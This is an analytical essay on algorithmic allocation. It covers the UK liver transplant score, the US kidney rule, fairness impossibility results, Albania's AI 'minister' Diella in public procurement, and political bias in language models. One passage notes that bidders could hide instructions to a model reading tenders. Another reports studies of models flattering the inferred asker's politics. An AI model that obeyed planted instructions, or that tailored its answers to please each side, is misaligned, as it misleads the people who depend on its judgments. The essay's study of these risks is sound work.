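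A patient group warned the health service about this in 2015, three years before the scheme began. It said the limit would understate younger people's gains, and that they would lose time to start careers and families while they waited. In 2023, Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist at the University of Birmingham, told the Financial Times that if you were under 45, however ill, it was "impossible for you to score high enough" to get priority.

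A modelling study by Attia, Webb and colleagues (2024) supports a somewhat weaker claim. They report that the score predicts more benefit for older patients, including some not ill enough to qualify for the waiting list, than for many younger patients with severe disease (quoted in PSC Support's *NLOS Review*, 2025). PSC Support is a charity for people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a bile duct disease that doctors often diagnose in people's twenties or thirties.

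According to the same study, death rates became more equal across age groups after the scheme began. This matters for whether the score is biased, because if its purpose is to prevent deaths on the waiting list, older people should get more livers when they are at greater risk. But the health service also promised more years of life from each liver, and the score can't properly serve that goal when it leaves out most of the years a young person stands to gain.

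The evidence on deaths is also mixed. Deaths fell in the first two years, and survival after transplants did not get worse, but the improvement is less clear over a longer period. Under the scheme, 6% to 12% of patients, depending on the year, died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list, compared with 10% to 11% before it, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's review. The pandemic disrupted some of those years. The score was also introduced alongside national sharing of livers, which could have saved lives by itself by moving livers to regions with sicker patients.

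Narayanan and colleagues suggest three remedies: collecting longer-term data, requiring the formula to produce an acceptable mix of ages among recipients, or removing age from the inputs. They like the third least. Removing a sensitive input often fails because the problem can lie in what the model predicts. Priya would still lose the liver because of the limit, even if the formula left out her age, as long as her blood results showed that she could survive for four years.

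### Patients with cancer

In a letter to the Lancet, *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* (2023), Attia, Rowe and colleagues criticised a stranger fault in the waiting-list predictions. If two patients were otherwise alike, the score predicted that the one with liver cancer would live longer without a transplant. Suppose it predicts that without a transplant the patient with cancer will live 3 years and the other 2, and that either will live 4.5 years with a new liver. The patient with cancer then gains 1.5 years and the other 2.5, so having cancer lowers a patient's priority. In roughly its first three years of use, the score rarely selected patients with cancer.

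A likely cause is that the developers built separate models for patients with and without cancer, each from its own set of records. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that the patients with cancer in the records may have been younger or healthier in other ways. Neither model looks wrong when examined alone, so the fault shows only when someone runs the same patient through both. Narayanan and colleagues compare the fault to one in an older model, which predicted a lower risk from pneumonia for people with asthma. The pattern was real, but it existed because hospitals sent people with asthma straight to intensive care. Researchers noticed the problem before anyone used that model.

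Prasad, Hakeem and colleagues, clinicians at hospitals in Leeds and London, replied to the critics in *UK liver transplantation allocation algorithm* (2023). According to a reader's comment on Narayanan and colleagues' essay, the clinicians argue that younger patients with cancer tend to have more stable livers and do badly after an early transplant because the cancer can return. They also pointed out that the score had reduced deaths on the waiting list. Their argument about cancer could justify a lower priority for some patients with the disease, but it doesn't explain why adding cancer to a patient's record should increase their predicted survival.

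The health service responded by changing the models. In October 2022, it recalculated the estimates behind the score. In May 2023, after a discussion in its monitoring committee, it stopped counting whether patients without cancer were in hospital, although this was a statistically significant factor. By April 2025, patient organisations were still asking whether the change for patients with cancer had worked.

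Ordinary software errors also affected the scheme. While updating its kidney and pancreas schemes in September 2019, the health service accidentally introduced an untested change that altered how many patients appeared on the liver lists, and took eight days to remove it.

### A review that turns back to need

When the health service reviewed the scheme in 2025, seven patient organisations jointly asked it to have independent experts check the calculation, reconsider the role of age and count quality of life. A score based on survival leaves out suffering that isn't fatal. One patient, whose liver disease caused constant itching, feared losing their sanity before getting a transplant. Another had planned suicide after a couple of years on the list.

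Patients with what the scheme calls a variant syndrome, a condition that is serious but less immediately dangerous, have a separate route. The computer randomly selects about 10% of the livers that reach this stage for them, and the patient who has been on the list longest goes first. The patient with the itch waited two years. Counting quality of life in the main score would help similar patients, but a formula that maximises quality-adjusted years can penalise disabled people, because someone with a permanent disability may rate lower after a transplant. The patient groups want poor quality of life before a transplant to raise a patient's priority, which largely avoids this problem.

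According to PSC Support's *NLOS*, the review's draft recommendations would replace predicted benefit with a score based on need. The new score would include quality of life and more clinical facts than the older measure of disease severity. Age would not count as an "unadjusted variable". Patients with certain diagnoses would receive extra points, people could calculate their own scores, and there would be an appeals process.

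Moving from benefit to need won't automatically help younger patients. Frank ranks above Priya under the need rule, as he does under the five-year limit. PSC Support recognises this, and accepts a needs-based system only if it includes other factors to make access fair. It also wants local doctors to keep control of livers from donors whose hearts have stopped until the new system has been shown to work, because those doctors have been able to help patients whom the national score put at a disadvantage.

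By the end of 2025, the review was complete and the health service was preparing to carry out its recommendations, Manas (2025) told transplant staff in *Medical Director Bulletin*. Ian Rowe, a co-author of the Lancet letter, is one of the two people leading this work. Progress may be slow, as PSC Support notes that some changes agreed under the old scheme had gone more than five years without being put into practice.

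### The American kidney rule

The United States publicly debated its formula for allocating kidneys before adopting it. In the early 2000s, patients and doctors worried that the existing rule overlooked medical urgency and might treat older people and some demographic groups unfairly. David Robinson describes the reform in *Voices in the Code* (2022).

An early proposal, Life Years From Transplant, resembled the British liver score but covered a lifetime instead of five years. It subtracted a patient's expected life on dialysis from their expected life with a new kidney. This produced the opposite problem with age, because young adults had the most years to gain and older patients would have lost many of their transplants. Older patients and others objected. The committee in charge later proposed matching most kidneys to patients within 15 years of the donor's age, but dropped the idea after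 federal civil-rights officials said it could amount to age discrimination.

The rule that took effect in December 2014 was a compromise. It offers the best 20% of kidneys first to the 20% of patients likely to live longest with a transplant. For most other kidneys, waiting time matters more, and it counts from the start of dialysis so that patients whose doctors were slow to list them don't lose out. Patients whose immune systems would reject most kidneys get extra points.

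Robinson concludes that the process led to better health for more people and a fairer allocation: "People raised their voices. People were heard." The DeepMind team behind the Habermas Machine repeats his verdict in *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, but says the process took 20 years and uses the delay to argue for faster deliberation with AI. Narayanan and colleagues say it took a decade, which fits the dates better if counted from 2004, when the committee began work. Either way, patients lived and died under a worse rule while the debate continued. A system that summarised their opinions in an afternoon might have shortened the consultation, but it could not have removed the legal objection or produced the medical data the committee needed.

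The rule for allocating kidneys has kept changing. Since March 2021, priority has depended partly on whether a patient is within 250 nautical miles of the donor's hospital, rather than in the same local district. The US transplant network also began designing a successor called continuous distribution, which gives each patient a single score that adds up points for urgency, expected survival, difficulty of finding a match, distance and other factors. In 2022 it asked the public to compare these factors in pairs to help set their weights. Lungs moved to such a system in March 2023, but the kidney version was still in development in early 2025.

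### When measures of fairness conflict

The British and American committees had to choose between goals that no formula could satisfy together. Suppose there are 12 organs and two groups of 12 patients, and each patient in the first group would gain 4 years from a transplant, while each in the second would gain 2.

| Aim | Organs to first group | Organs to second group | Total years gained |
|---|---|---|---|
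| Greatest total benefit | 12 | 0 | 48 |
| Equal shortfall | 8 | 4 | 40 |
| Equal rates of transplant | 6 | 6 | 36 |
| Equal total benefit | 4 | 8 | 32 |

All four aims seem reasonable. Maximising the total benefit saves the most years of life, but nobody in the second group gets an organ. Equalising the rates gives every patient a one-in-two chance of getting an organ. Equalising total benefit gives each group 16 years of life, so most organs go to the patients who gain least from them.

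Under equal shortfall, each group falls short of the most it could have gained by the same amount. With all 12 organs, the first group would gain 48 years and the second 24. If they get 8 and 4 organs, they gain 32 and 8 years, so each falls 16 years short. This rule gives more organs to the first group, whereas equalising gains would give more to the second. *Trade-offs between Group Fairness Metrics in Societal Resource Allocation* derives this conflict in a general form and shows that it arises because groups respond differently to the same help.

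Jo, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness in Contextual Resource Allocation Systems*, distinguish fairness in who receives a resource from fairness in how people fare afterwards, and prove that the two are usually incompatible. The reason is visible in a simple equation. If a group's members would live *b* years without a transplant and gain *g* years with one, and a fraction *r* of them receive one, their average survival is

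*b* + *r* × *g*

Suppose the first group would live 1 year without transplants and the second 2 years. With 12 organs and equal rates, *r* is one-half and both groups average 3 years (1 + 2 and 2 + 1), so equal treatment produces equal outcomes. With only 8 organs, *r* is one-third and the averages are about 2.3 and 2.7 years. The two kinds of fairness coincide only when the number of organs makes the differences between the groups cancel out, or when there are no differences.

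Jo and colleagues also show that ranking people by their risk usually leads to unequal outcomes between groups, even if the risk estimates are correct. Two patients who are equally likely to die without a transplant may gain very different amounts from one. A policy that uses group membership as well as risk and expected gain can make outcomes at least as equal as one that ignores group membership. This is a reason to be cautious about removing age from the liver score, although using group membership openly may be unlawful or unacceptable for other reasons.

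Another impossibility result concerns the predictions themselves. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved that no risk score can meet three conditions at once unless it predicts perfectly or the groups have the same death rate. First, the score must be accurate within each group, so that, for example, 30% of the patients given a 30% risk of death do die. Second, patients who die must have the same average score in both groups. Third, patients who survive must also have the same average score in both groups.

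In *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), Alexandra Chouldechova proved a similar result for scores that sort people into high and low risk. Imagine that 40 out of 100 patients in one group would die within a year, and 20 out of 100 in another. In each group, a test identifies three-quarters of those who would die, and three-quarters of the people it marks as high-risk would die. In the first group it marks 40 people, including 10 of the 60 who would survive, or 17%. In the second it marks 20, including 5 of the 80 who would survive, or 6%. The first two rates are the same in both groups, but survivors in the first group are more than twice as likely to be wrongly marked as high-risk. Better data would reduce the errors, but could not make all three rates equal across the groups as long as some errors remained and the death rates differed.

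These theorems only rule out satisfying certain fairness measures together, and someone has to decide which one matters most for a particular good. Some allocations are still more unfair than others. In the example with 12 organs, giving each group 3 and wasting 6 would equalise the rates, but both groups would be worse off than if each received 6.

### Local justice

*Local Justice* (1992), by the social theorist Jon Elster, examines how institutions make this decision when they distribute particular goods and burdens, such as organs, university places and military service. Theories of redistribution like those tested in the Democratic AI game deal with income in general. Elster's cases, by contrast, are local because fairly independent institutions choose their own principles, which differ between goods and between countries.

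Most institutions combine several principles, and the British liver scheme is typical. Its formula ranks most adults by predicted benefit, but much of the scheme lies outside the formula. A lottery sets aside some livers for patients with variant syndromes, who receive them in queue order. Children get special priority, and location determines who is offered livers from donors whose hearts have stopped.

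Elster also divides such decisions into three levels. Governments determine how much of a good is available, institutions decide who gets it, and individuals act in ways that affect their chances of getting it. A designer who considers only how institutions choose recipients may overlook a better remedy at another level. More donors or better use of donated livers would help both Priya and Frank. In its first seven and a half years, the UK scheme offered 2,006 livers through a fast-track process after they had been declined at every earlier stage, and surgeons transplanted 777 of them.

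Das argues that designers of allocation systems should engage more closely with this literature, because it records how societies have set objectives for such problems over time. He also thinks data and better predictions create new possibilities and risks. A hospital committee in the 1960s could not have ranked patients by predicted years gained.

One objection to Das's proposal is that institutions' past practice may have been wrong. In the 1960s, a committee in Seattle used patients' social standing, including their income and church attendance, to help decide who would receive dialysis. This was local justice in Elster's sense, but it was widely condemned. The proposal works better if designers treat past practice as a source of arguments to examine, including arguments about why some principles failed.

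Someone may narrowly miss out on a university place, then a job, then housing and finally a liver, even if each institution followed a defensible rule. Each institution allocates only its own good, so nobody compensates for the run of bad luck, and no single institution can fix this. A transplant service could try to take it into account, but it would need to know a great deal about its patients' lives and would come close to judging their social worth again.

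### Arguing with a formula

Defenders of formulas can reply that people can at least see and challenge the choices in them. Narayanan and colleagues partly agree. Individual doctors used to make transplant decisions with little formal reasoning or accountability, and nobody could test a doctor's judgment, as they can a formula, by entering the same patient with and without cancer. The liver score's treatment of young people became a public issue partly because others could reproduce its results.

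Sarah Meredith, the patient at the centre of the Financial Times investigation, was 31 and had cystic fibrosis. She discovered by accident that a score would decide whether she got a liver. Her doctors knew little about it, and when she asked the health service for an explanation, it repeatedly told her that she wouldn't understand. She worked out how the score treated younger patients by using an online calculator built by Ewen Harrison, a surgeon and one of the score's critics, and his team. The calculator let her change the inputs and see the result without understanding the equations. She still had no way to appeal, and her doctors could not override the score.

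Some arguments are also easier to put into a formula than others. Years of life are easy to add up, but a committee would find it very hard to agree on a penalty for patients whose drinking damaged their livers, and many people would oppose any figure it chose. Trivedi said patients thought the treatment of young people especially unfair because young people with liver disease were often born with it or developed it as children. Narayanan and colleagues fear that maximising total benefit can become the goal because it is convenient, without the public ever choosing it. But leaving drinking out may make a system fairer, since doctors who made such judgments privately could punish patients for habits they disliked.

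The recommended calculator and appeals process would give patients much of what Meredith lacked. An appeal can correct a wrong blood result or address a case the designers did not foresee, but it can't settle whether five years was the right limit, because changing it would affect every other patient's place on the list. The patient group that objected to the limit in 2015 did so through official channels and at the right time, when the health service could have changed the rule before anyone's place depended on it.

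## Albania's virtual minister for public tenders

Critics could test the liver score because they could find out how it worked. In Albania, the government announced that an AI system called Diella would award public contracts, and officials finished drafting the project's technical specifications about a year later. Diella began as a chatbot. By November 2026 the government had published no evidence that Diella had evaluated a bid.

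### From chatbot to minister

The National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI) developed Diella using technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, according to ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción, envuelta en un escándalo* (2026). AKSHI launched the assistant in January 2025 on e-Albania, the portal where citizens apply for certificates and other public services. By that September, Diella had logged 972,000 interactions and 36,000 documents carried its digital seal, according to the cabinet's website, as quoted in JavaNews' *Padia e PD kundër ministres Diella, Gjykata Kushtetuese tërhiqet për vendim*.

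On 11 September 2025, Rama presented Diella as a member of his next cabinet. Akin Gump's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025), a law firm's summary of the announcement, says Diella would ensure clean tenders by "independently and objectively assessing each submission". According to Reporter.gr's *Ράμα*, Rama said that Diella would manage and award all public tenders. He promised a country where tenders were "100% free of corruption".

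A week later, the government played parliament a recorded speech in which the avatar, a woman in traditional dress, promised decisions free of favouritism. *Albania's AI-generated minister addresses parliament* (Semini, 2025) quotes its reply to the objection that ministers must be human, which was that the constitution "doesn't speak of chromosomes, of flesh or blood". Opposition members shouted and banged their desks until the speaker suspended the debate after 25 minutes. Artan Fuga, a professor of communications, told DW that the avatar was a political distraction because the opposition debated it instead of the government's programme.

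Anila Bisha, the actor whose face and voice Diella's avatar uses, is suing the government. Shehu (2026), in *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania*, reports that she signed a one-year contract for the e-Albania assistant and that she says nobody told her it would become a minister. She wants €1 million in damages, and the government says her claim has no basis. That same month, February 2026, Diella won a prize for government innovation at a summit in Dubai, although it was still a chatbot.

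### A minister in name only

President Bajram Begaj's decree appointing the cabinet did not list Diella among the ministers. It gave Rama responsibility for "the establishment and functioning of the virtual minister", as did the decree appointing him. DW reports that Article 100 of the constitution requires every member of the cabinet to be a natural person.

Thirty-nine MPs from the opposition Democratic Party asked the Constitutional Court to strike out these clauses. They argued that the president had created a ministry and given the prime minister duties that no law provided for. They said only parliament could create a body of ministerial rank, according to NOA's *Kushtetuesja çon 'Diellën' në seancë plenare* (2025). The Court held a hearing in May 2026, rejected the request on 8 October and published its reasons on 9 November.

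The Court's reasons were mostly about jurisdiction. As 24 ore's *Zbardhet vendimi për "Diellën"* (2026) explains, the Court found that the clauses concerned one named office-holder and set no general rules, so it could not review them as it would a law. The members also could not bring a dispute over constitutional powers, because they had not shown that anyone had interfered with their own powers. The Court therefore did not decide whether Albania may have an AI minister. Two judges dissented, arguing that a minister must be a person who bears political and legal responsibility, and that presenting Diella as a minister was more than a matter of image.

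The Court ruled for Rama's government, but its reasoning leaves Diella's title with no legal meaning. It described Diella as a platform that officials use to process data, with no legal personality and no capacity to act independently. Its decision, quoted in *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026), adds that Diella lacks the features of a ministry, such as its own structure, assets and legal liability. The usual rules on who may hold office do not apply to it.

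According to Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026), the judges also set conditions for any public body that uses AI. The body needs a clear legal basis, human supervision, protection against hacking and discrimination, and a way to suspend the system if someone may have tampered with its data. The official who holds the legal power always remains responsible and can't use the technology as an excuse.

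### What Diella does in procurement

Officials have described Diella's role in tenders quite differently over time:

| Date | Speaker | Diella's role in tenders |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Edi Rama | Manages and awards all of them |
| Early 2026 | Edi Rama, quoted by El País | Processes data quickly, but does not take final decisions |
| September 2026 | Reida Kashta, head of the Public Procurement Agency | Still in development, with technical specifications only just drafted |
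| November 2026 | Edi Rama | Will supervise several stages of a new system, while people take the decisions |

Kashta was speaking to the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network, which concluded that Diella's role in tenders was still unclear. Two months later, Rama presented a new model in which a central purchasing body buys on behalf of ministries. In the speech, which the government's Media and Information Agency published as *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, he said Albania was ready to start building the model's electronic system.

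Under the plan, companies would no longer have to collect certificates for each bid, because officials could open a virtual file on every business, drawn from more than 40 public registers. AI would help analyse risks and draft tender documents. Technical specifications, price ceilings and the evaluation of bids would be "under Diella's supervision". Rama also promised that people would still make the decisions, but it is unclear how much would be left for them to decide.

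The usage figures the government cites come from Diella's work on e-Albania. A video for the November presentation claimed more than 3 million interactions and 160,000 sealed documents since the launch. It also claimed about 20,000 interactions a day for the newest version, which citizens can write to in ordinary language. According to 24 ore's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*, the video described procurement as a future task.

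Economy minister Delina Ibrahimaj aims to bring AI into procurement by "autumn of next year". The government's announcement, the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, is undated but seems to be from 2026. That would make the target autumn 2027, two years after Diella's appointment. UNOPS, the UN agency for project services and procurement, is to give the central purchasing body six months of technical help. Rama has also announced a second virtual assistant, "Gjoni", which will join Diella in the new system, according to 24 ore's *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual*.

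Little is known about how this will work. A month after the appointment, DW found that the government had given no details of Diella's training data, code or human supervision. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reports that by August 2026 the government had promised that Diella's decisions would be auditable, but had not fully explained how oversight of tenders would work. One missing detail is Diella's objective. A system that looks for the lowest price, one that looks for the best value and one that looks for signs of fraud would often favour different bidders.

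### The case against AKSHI's directors

In December 2025, a special court put AKSHI's director, Mirlinda Karçanaj, and her deputy, Hava Delibashi, under house arrest at the request of SPAK, Albania's special prosecution office against corruption and organised crime. SPAK accuses both of violating the equality of bidders in public tenders and of belonging to a structured criminal group, according to Radio Nacional's *E akuzuar si pjesë e grupit kriminal në AKSHI, Mirlinda Karcanaj del*.

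Prosecutors allege that officials rigged tenders in exchange for bribes, including cash hidden in wine boxes. Albeu's *Former AKSHI director Mirlinda Karçanaj appears at SPAK over tender case* reports that they suspect the two directors of unlawfully setting criteria to favour certain companies. Prosecutors also accuse two businessmen of intimidating rival bidders into dropping their appeals. They suspect that a technology entrepreneur who had appealed against more than a dozen AKSHI tenders was kidnapped and threatened with death in 2025. The authorities have seized about €40 million in assets from several suspects.

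None of this has been proved in court. SPAK had charged the suspects but not indicted any of them by August 2026, and it was still investigating in early November. Delibashi left house arrest in March, and the High Court later released Karçanaj from house arrest on condition that she report to the authorities. In a television appearance covered by JavaNews' *Nuk pres të më besojë njeri”. Karçanaj thyen heshtjen*, she defended the agency's digital services and asked for a process that did not presume her guilt.

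Diella's development was not among the suspect tenders, and there is no sign that anyone has used the platform to commit fraud. The investigation is still relevant to the project because AKSHI runs Diella and reports directly to Rama, as the journalist Anliker notes in the Neue Zürcher Zeitung. The alleged methods also show which kinds of corruption an automated evaluator would miss.

### Where the discretion goes

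Suppose a ministry wants to buy computers for schools. Company A offers them for €1 million and has completed three similar contracts. Company B asks €1.25 million and has completed ten. The software gives the cheapest bid 100 points for price and the other bid proportionally fewer, so A gets 100 and B gets 80. It also gives ten points for each earlier contract, up to 100, so A gets 30 for experience and B gets 100.

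| Rule | Company A | Company B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price counts for 80%, experience for 20% | 86 | 84 | A |
| Price counts for 70%, experience for 30% | 79 | 86 | B |
| Bidders need at least five earlier contracts | Excluded | Only bidder | B |

Company A wins if price counts for more than about 78% of the score, and company B wins if it counts for less. An official who wants B to win no longer has to falsify the evaluation. The official can set the weight for price at 70% instead of 80%, which sounds reasonable, or require five earlier contracts. The software then calculates the result correctly, and its records show that it applied the same rule to both companies.

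Automation therefore moves discretion from the officials who compare bids to the people who write the specifications, set the criteria and run the system. The allegation about unlawful criteria concerns decisions made before bids are compared, and a program that only scored bids would still apply a rigged criterion.

El País reports that Rama has argued that technology has no friends, accepts no coffees and fears no reprisals. But rival bidders can still fear reprisals. If a company drops an appeal because of threats, the system records only the withdrawal.

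There are other ways to corrupt the system once it is running. Someone who can change the scoring code can affect every tender at once, whereas a bribed evaluator affects only the tenders they assess. Someone who can edit one of the 40 registers can get a company excluded by recording a false tax debt against it. If a large language model reads the bids, a company could also hide instructions to the model in its documents, as a participant might do with an AI mediator. Central control leaves fewer places to monitor, but makes each one more valuable to a criminal. Jorida Tabaku, an opposition member of parliament, warns that AI without institutional integrity could become a "black box" that centralises power instead of exposing abuse.

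### What automation could still improve

A defender can accept all this and still prefer the software. When officials choose a winner in private, the losing companies may never learn why they lost. A formula has to be written before it can rank the bids, and it applies to every bidder. If the ministry publishes it in advance, company A can object to the five-contract rule before the deadline. If the system also records who wrote the rule and when, a prosecutor knows whom to question first. Moving discretion to the designers can be an improvement if outsiders can see what the designers do.

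With standard steps and shared registers, companies would also have to ask officials for things less often, which would leave fewer occasions for bribes. Brojka (2026), in *AI in public Procurement*, argues that digitalisation can reduce manual work in procurement and make oversight easier. Albania clearly needs that oversight, having prosecuted 30 former high officials in corruption cases and convicted ten. Andi Hoxhaj, a legal scholar at King's College London, told El País that Diella's purpose is to detect irregularities and check whether companies qualify to bid. This is a more modest job than awarding contracts, and Hoxhaj said it is too early to judge the results.

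Rama's figures are better evidence for digital procurement than for an AI minister. He says that direct negotiations without prior notice fell from 31% of procedures in 2012 to 2.4% last year, and that 23% of Albanian contracts in 2025 had only one bidder, compared with 32.3% in the EU. If these figures are right, Albania made this progress before Diella had any known role in tenders. They are also weak evidence on the kind of rigging SPAK alleges, because those tenders had rival bidders who could appeal.

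Evidence from other countries suggests that putting tenders online can improve public works, but may not lower prices as supporters hope. In 2016 the economist Benjamin Olken and colleagues reported on public works in India and Indonesia, where some regions had adopted electronic tendering before others. They found no fall in the prices governments paid, but roads were better in India, delays were shorter in Indonesia, and more of the winning companies came from outside the region. This fits the idea that electronic systems weaken the influence of local connections, although neither country had handed evaluation to AI.

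Neighbouring Kosovo also has an electronic procurement system, but much still depends on people. Albeu's *Prokurimi publik kap vlerën rekord prej 1.175 miliardë eurosh* reports that 93.6% of procedures there were open in 2025, and that negotiated procedures without publication had fallen to one of their lowest levels in a decade. The head of the procurement regulator told members of parliament that the agency mainly checks tenders' administrative conditions, especially potentially discriminatory criteria, and lacks the staff to examine the technical side as closely. Its opinions are not binding. One member complained that public bodies plan late, create emergencies and then use them to avoid open competition. Another asked whether the system had come to depend on private operators, since national auditors had warned in 2023 that the regulator lacked the expertise to manage it.

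Brazil's federal audit court uses software at the earlier stage. Its program, Alice, searches tender notices for suspicious clauses and alerts the court's auditors, who decide whether to investigate. These auditors work for a different institution from the officials doing the buying, whereas the Albanian agency that runs Diella has itself bought large amounts of technology through tenders.

### Who answers for a mistake

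Suppose the new system excludes a company because a register wrongly shows that it owes tax. The tax office keeps the register, AKSHI runs the software, an outside supplier may provide the model, and an official at the purchasing body signs the decision. Rama is responsible for how the virtual minister functions. Under the Constitutional Court's reasoning, the official with the legal power to make the decision must answer for the result.

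This settles whom the company can hold responsible, but the official may have had no way to notice the error. ABC Color reports that nobody has been named as legally responsible for Diella's decisions. Ilir Kristaqi, a digital expert in Tirana who considers Diella an ordinary online service with a face, thinks the government should name someone. Naming someone would help only if that person could inspect the system and stop it.

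Politicians could also use the avatar to deflect criticism. The Lowy Institute's *Albania's AI-generated minister* quotes an observer's joke that they could "blame the bot" for unpopular decisions. The Court has ruled out that excuse in law. It would be harder to use in politics too if officials had to give their own reasons for each award and publish how often they rejected the system's recommendation. An appeals body would also need the criteria, the data and a record of every change to the code. Someone other than AKSHI should keep that record, since the agency could otherwise alter the evidence of its own mistakes.

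## Whose values the system carries

If Diella uses a large language model to read bids, many of the judgments behind an award come from the model's training text, the people who rated its answers, and the instructions its developer and users give it. Nobody writes these judgments down as rules, so even a complete record of changes to Diella's code would not include them. The same is true of a model that drafts a statement for a divided group.

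### Where the values enter

A language model learns by predicting a huge body of text, so a government that fills the web with its own news can influence what the model produces. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced this effect in six studies, which ranged from searching open training datasets for state-coordinated media to testing commercial systems. Models gave more positive answers about China's institutions and leaders when asked the same questions in Chinese rather than English. Waight and colleagues also found that models favoured governments more in the languages of countries with less media freedom, though they call this result correlational.

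Developers then adjust the model towards answers that human raters prefer. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) gave early evidence that this step changes a model's apparent politics. Its test, OpinionQA, compared nine models' answers to 1,498 survey questions with the answers of 60 groups of Americans. Models tuned with human feedback gave answers closer to those of liberal, educated and wealthier people than untuned models did.

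Recruiting a more varied set of raters would not remove every bias. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports that reward models trained on the same preference data had different value biases depending on which language model they were built on. This matters for the Habermas Machine, which uses a reward model to select the drafts a group sees.

Some developers also write principles and train the model to follow them. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) lists several that the company has used for Claude since early 2024. One is that nobody should be able to tell from the model's answers whether it is conservative or liberal, and another is that the model should respect traditional values alongside more progressive views. Many people would accept both principles, but "conservative" and "liberal" are the terms of American politics, and a dispute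 over land or language may not fit them.

Whoever deploys the model can also change its behaviour through the system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before a conversation. Anthropic found that these instructions can substantially change political answers, and it lets customers who build their own products configure Claude to reflect their own values. Two ministries using the same model as a mediator could therefore find that it behaves quite differently.

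When a system combines several people's preferences, the rule for combining them also carries values. The DeepMind team points out in *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* that a designer could change the Habermas Machine's voting rule to amplify minority voices on purpose. A voting rule is at least short enough for the people it affects to read, unlike the training text.

### Political slant and the person asking

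Researchers have usually measured a model's politics by giving it a questionnaire. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave three questionnaires to six models, including OpenAI's GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. One consisted of 1,540 survey questions with known answers from Democrats and Republicans.

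They measured how far the model's distribution of answers was from each party's. Suppose a question has three options, from "agree" to "disagree", and Democrats split 60–30–10, Republicans 10–30–60 and the model 40–40–20. Moving 20% of the answers from the first option to the second, and 10% from the second to the third, turns the Democrats' split into the model's. Each move is one step, so the distance is 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. The distance to the Republicans is 0.7, so the model counts as closer to the Democrats.

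All six models were closer to Democrats on 57% to 63% of the questions, and on 75% to 82% of the 293 most partisan ones. The researchers then took 500 partisan questions and changed only how the person asking described themselves:

| Description of the asker | Questions on which the model was closer to Democrats |
|---|---|
| None | 70–77% |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% |

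An asker described as a university researcher studying AI got almost the same answers as one with no description. When Törnberg and Schimmel asked the models which answer an undescribed asker wanted to hear, the models picked the Democrats' answer 75% of the time. They conclude that the usual questionnaires partly measure how models adapt to a presumed academic.

The slant is still real, since someone who says nothing about their politics gets left-leaning answers. A model's report of what an asker wants is also weak evidence of what caused its answer. But the size of the shift matters for mediation, because a mediator nearly always learns something about each side's politics. If it adapts its answers to each side in private, each may believe that the mediator shares its view. The flattery in Bergen and Kraus's experiment shows how this could harden positions before talks begin.

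### Whether questionnaires predict behaviour

Rozado (2025), in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, objects that people rarely ask a chatbot to choose from a fixed list of political answers, so its choices may be a poor guide to its ordinary work. The results also depend on details of the test. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) tested eight models on the Political Compass, a questionnaire that places people on an economic left–right scale and a libertarian–authoritarian one. It sampled 300 combinations of wording, language, answer format and other conditions. Most models leaned towards the libertarian left on average, but their positions changed substantially with the instructions, language and answer format.

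The same researchers told models to take on political roles and then gave them practical tasks. The roles affected the results, but the effects varied with the task and the data and could not be predicted simply from a model's place on the compass. A questionnaire score is therefore a poor guide to what a model will do as a mediator. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (Chen and Elderson Nosti, 2026) proposes a measure closer to real politics, which compares how models would vote on parliamentary motions with the parties' recorded votes.

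Developers have started to test what models write. Anthropic's test contains 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, such as requests for an essay defending the Democrats' health policy and an essay defending the Republicans'. A grading model checks whether both essays have similar depth, engagement and evidence. The scores for even-handedness were 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for xAI's Grok 4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Meta's Llama 4.

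The small gaps among the top four mean little, because the grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was one of the models being compared, and the Claude models had a system prompt telling them to be even-handed while GPT-5 and Gemini had none. Anthropic checked the grading with GPT-5, which agreed with Sonnet on 92% of individual pairs. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* says the two graders disagreed most about Llama 4, partly because GPT-5 sometimes accepted a polite answer that didn't do what the user had asked. Two graders with the same instructions can therefore apply different standards of fairness.

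OpenAI had published its own test a month earlier, in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025). The test used about 500 prompts to check for faults such as presenting political opinions as the model's own or covering only one side. The company estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers showed signs of political bias. That estimate covers all of ChatGPT's answers, most of which have nothing to do with politics, so it is weak evidence of how the model would handle a bitter dispute.

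### Languages and countries

An early study of national leanings, *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus et al., 2023), introduced GlobalOpinionQA, a set of 2,556 questions from international surveys. The model tested gave answers closest to those of people in the United States and some European and South American countries. Translating the questions into another language did not necessarily make the model's answers closest to those of that language's speakers.

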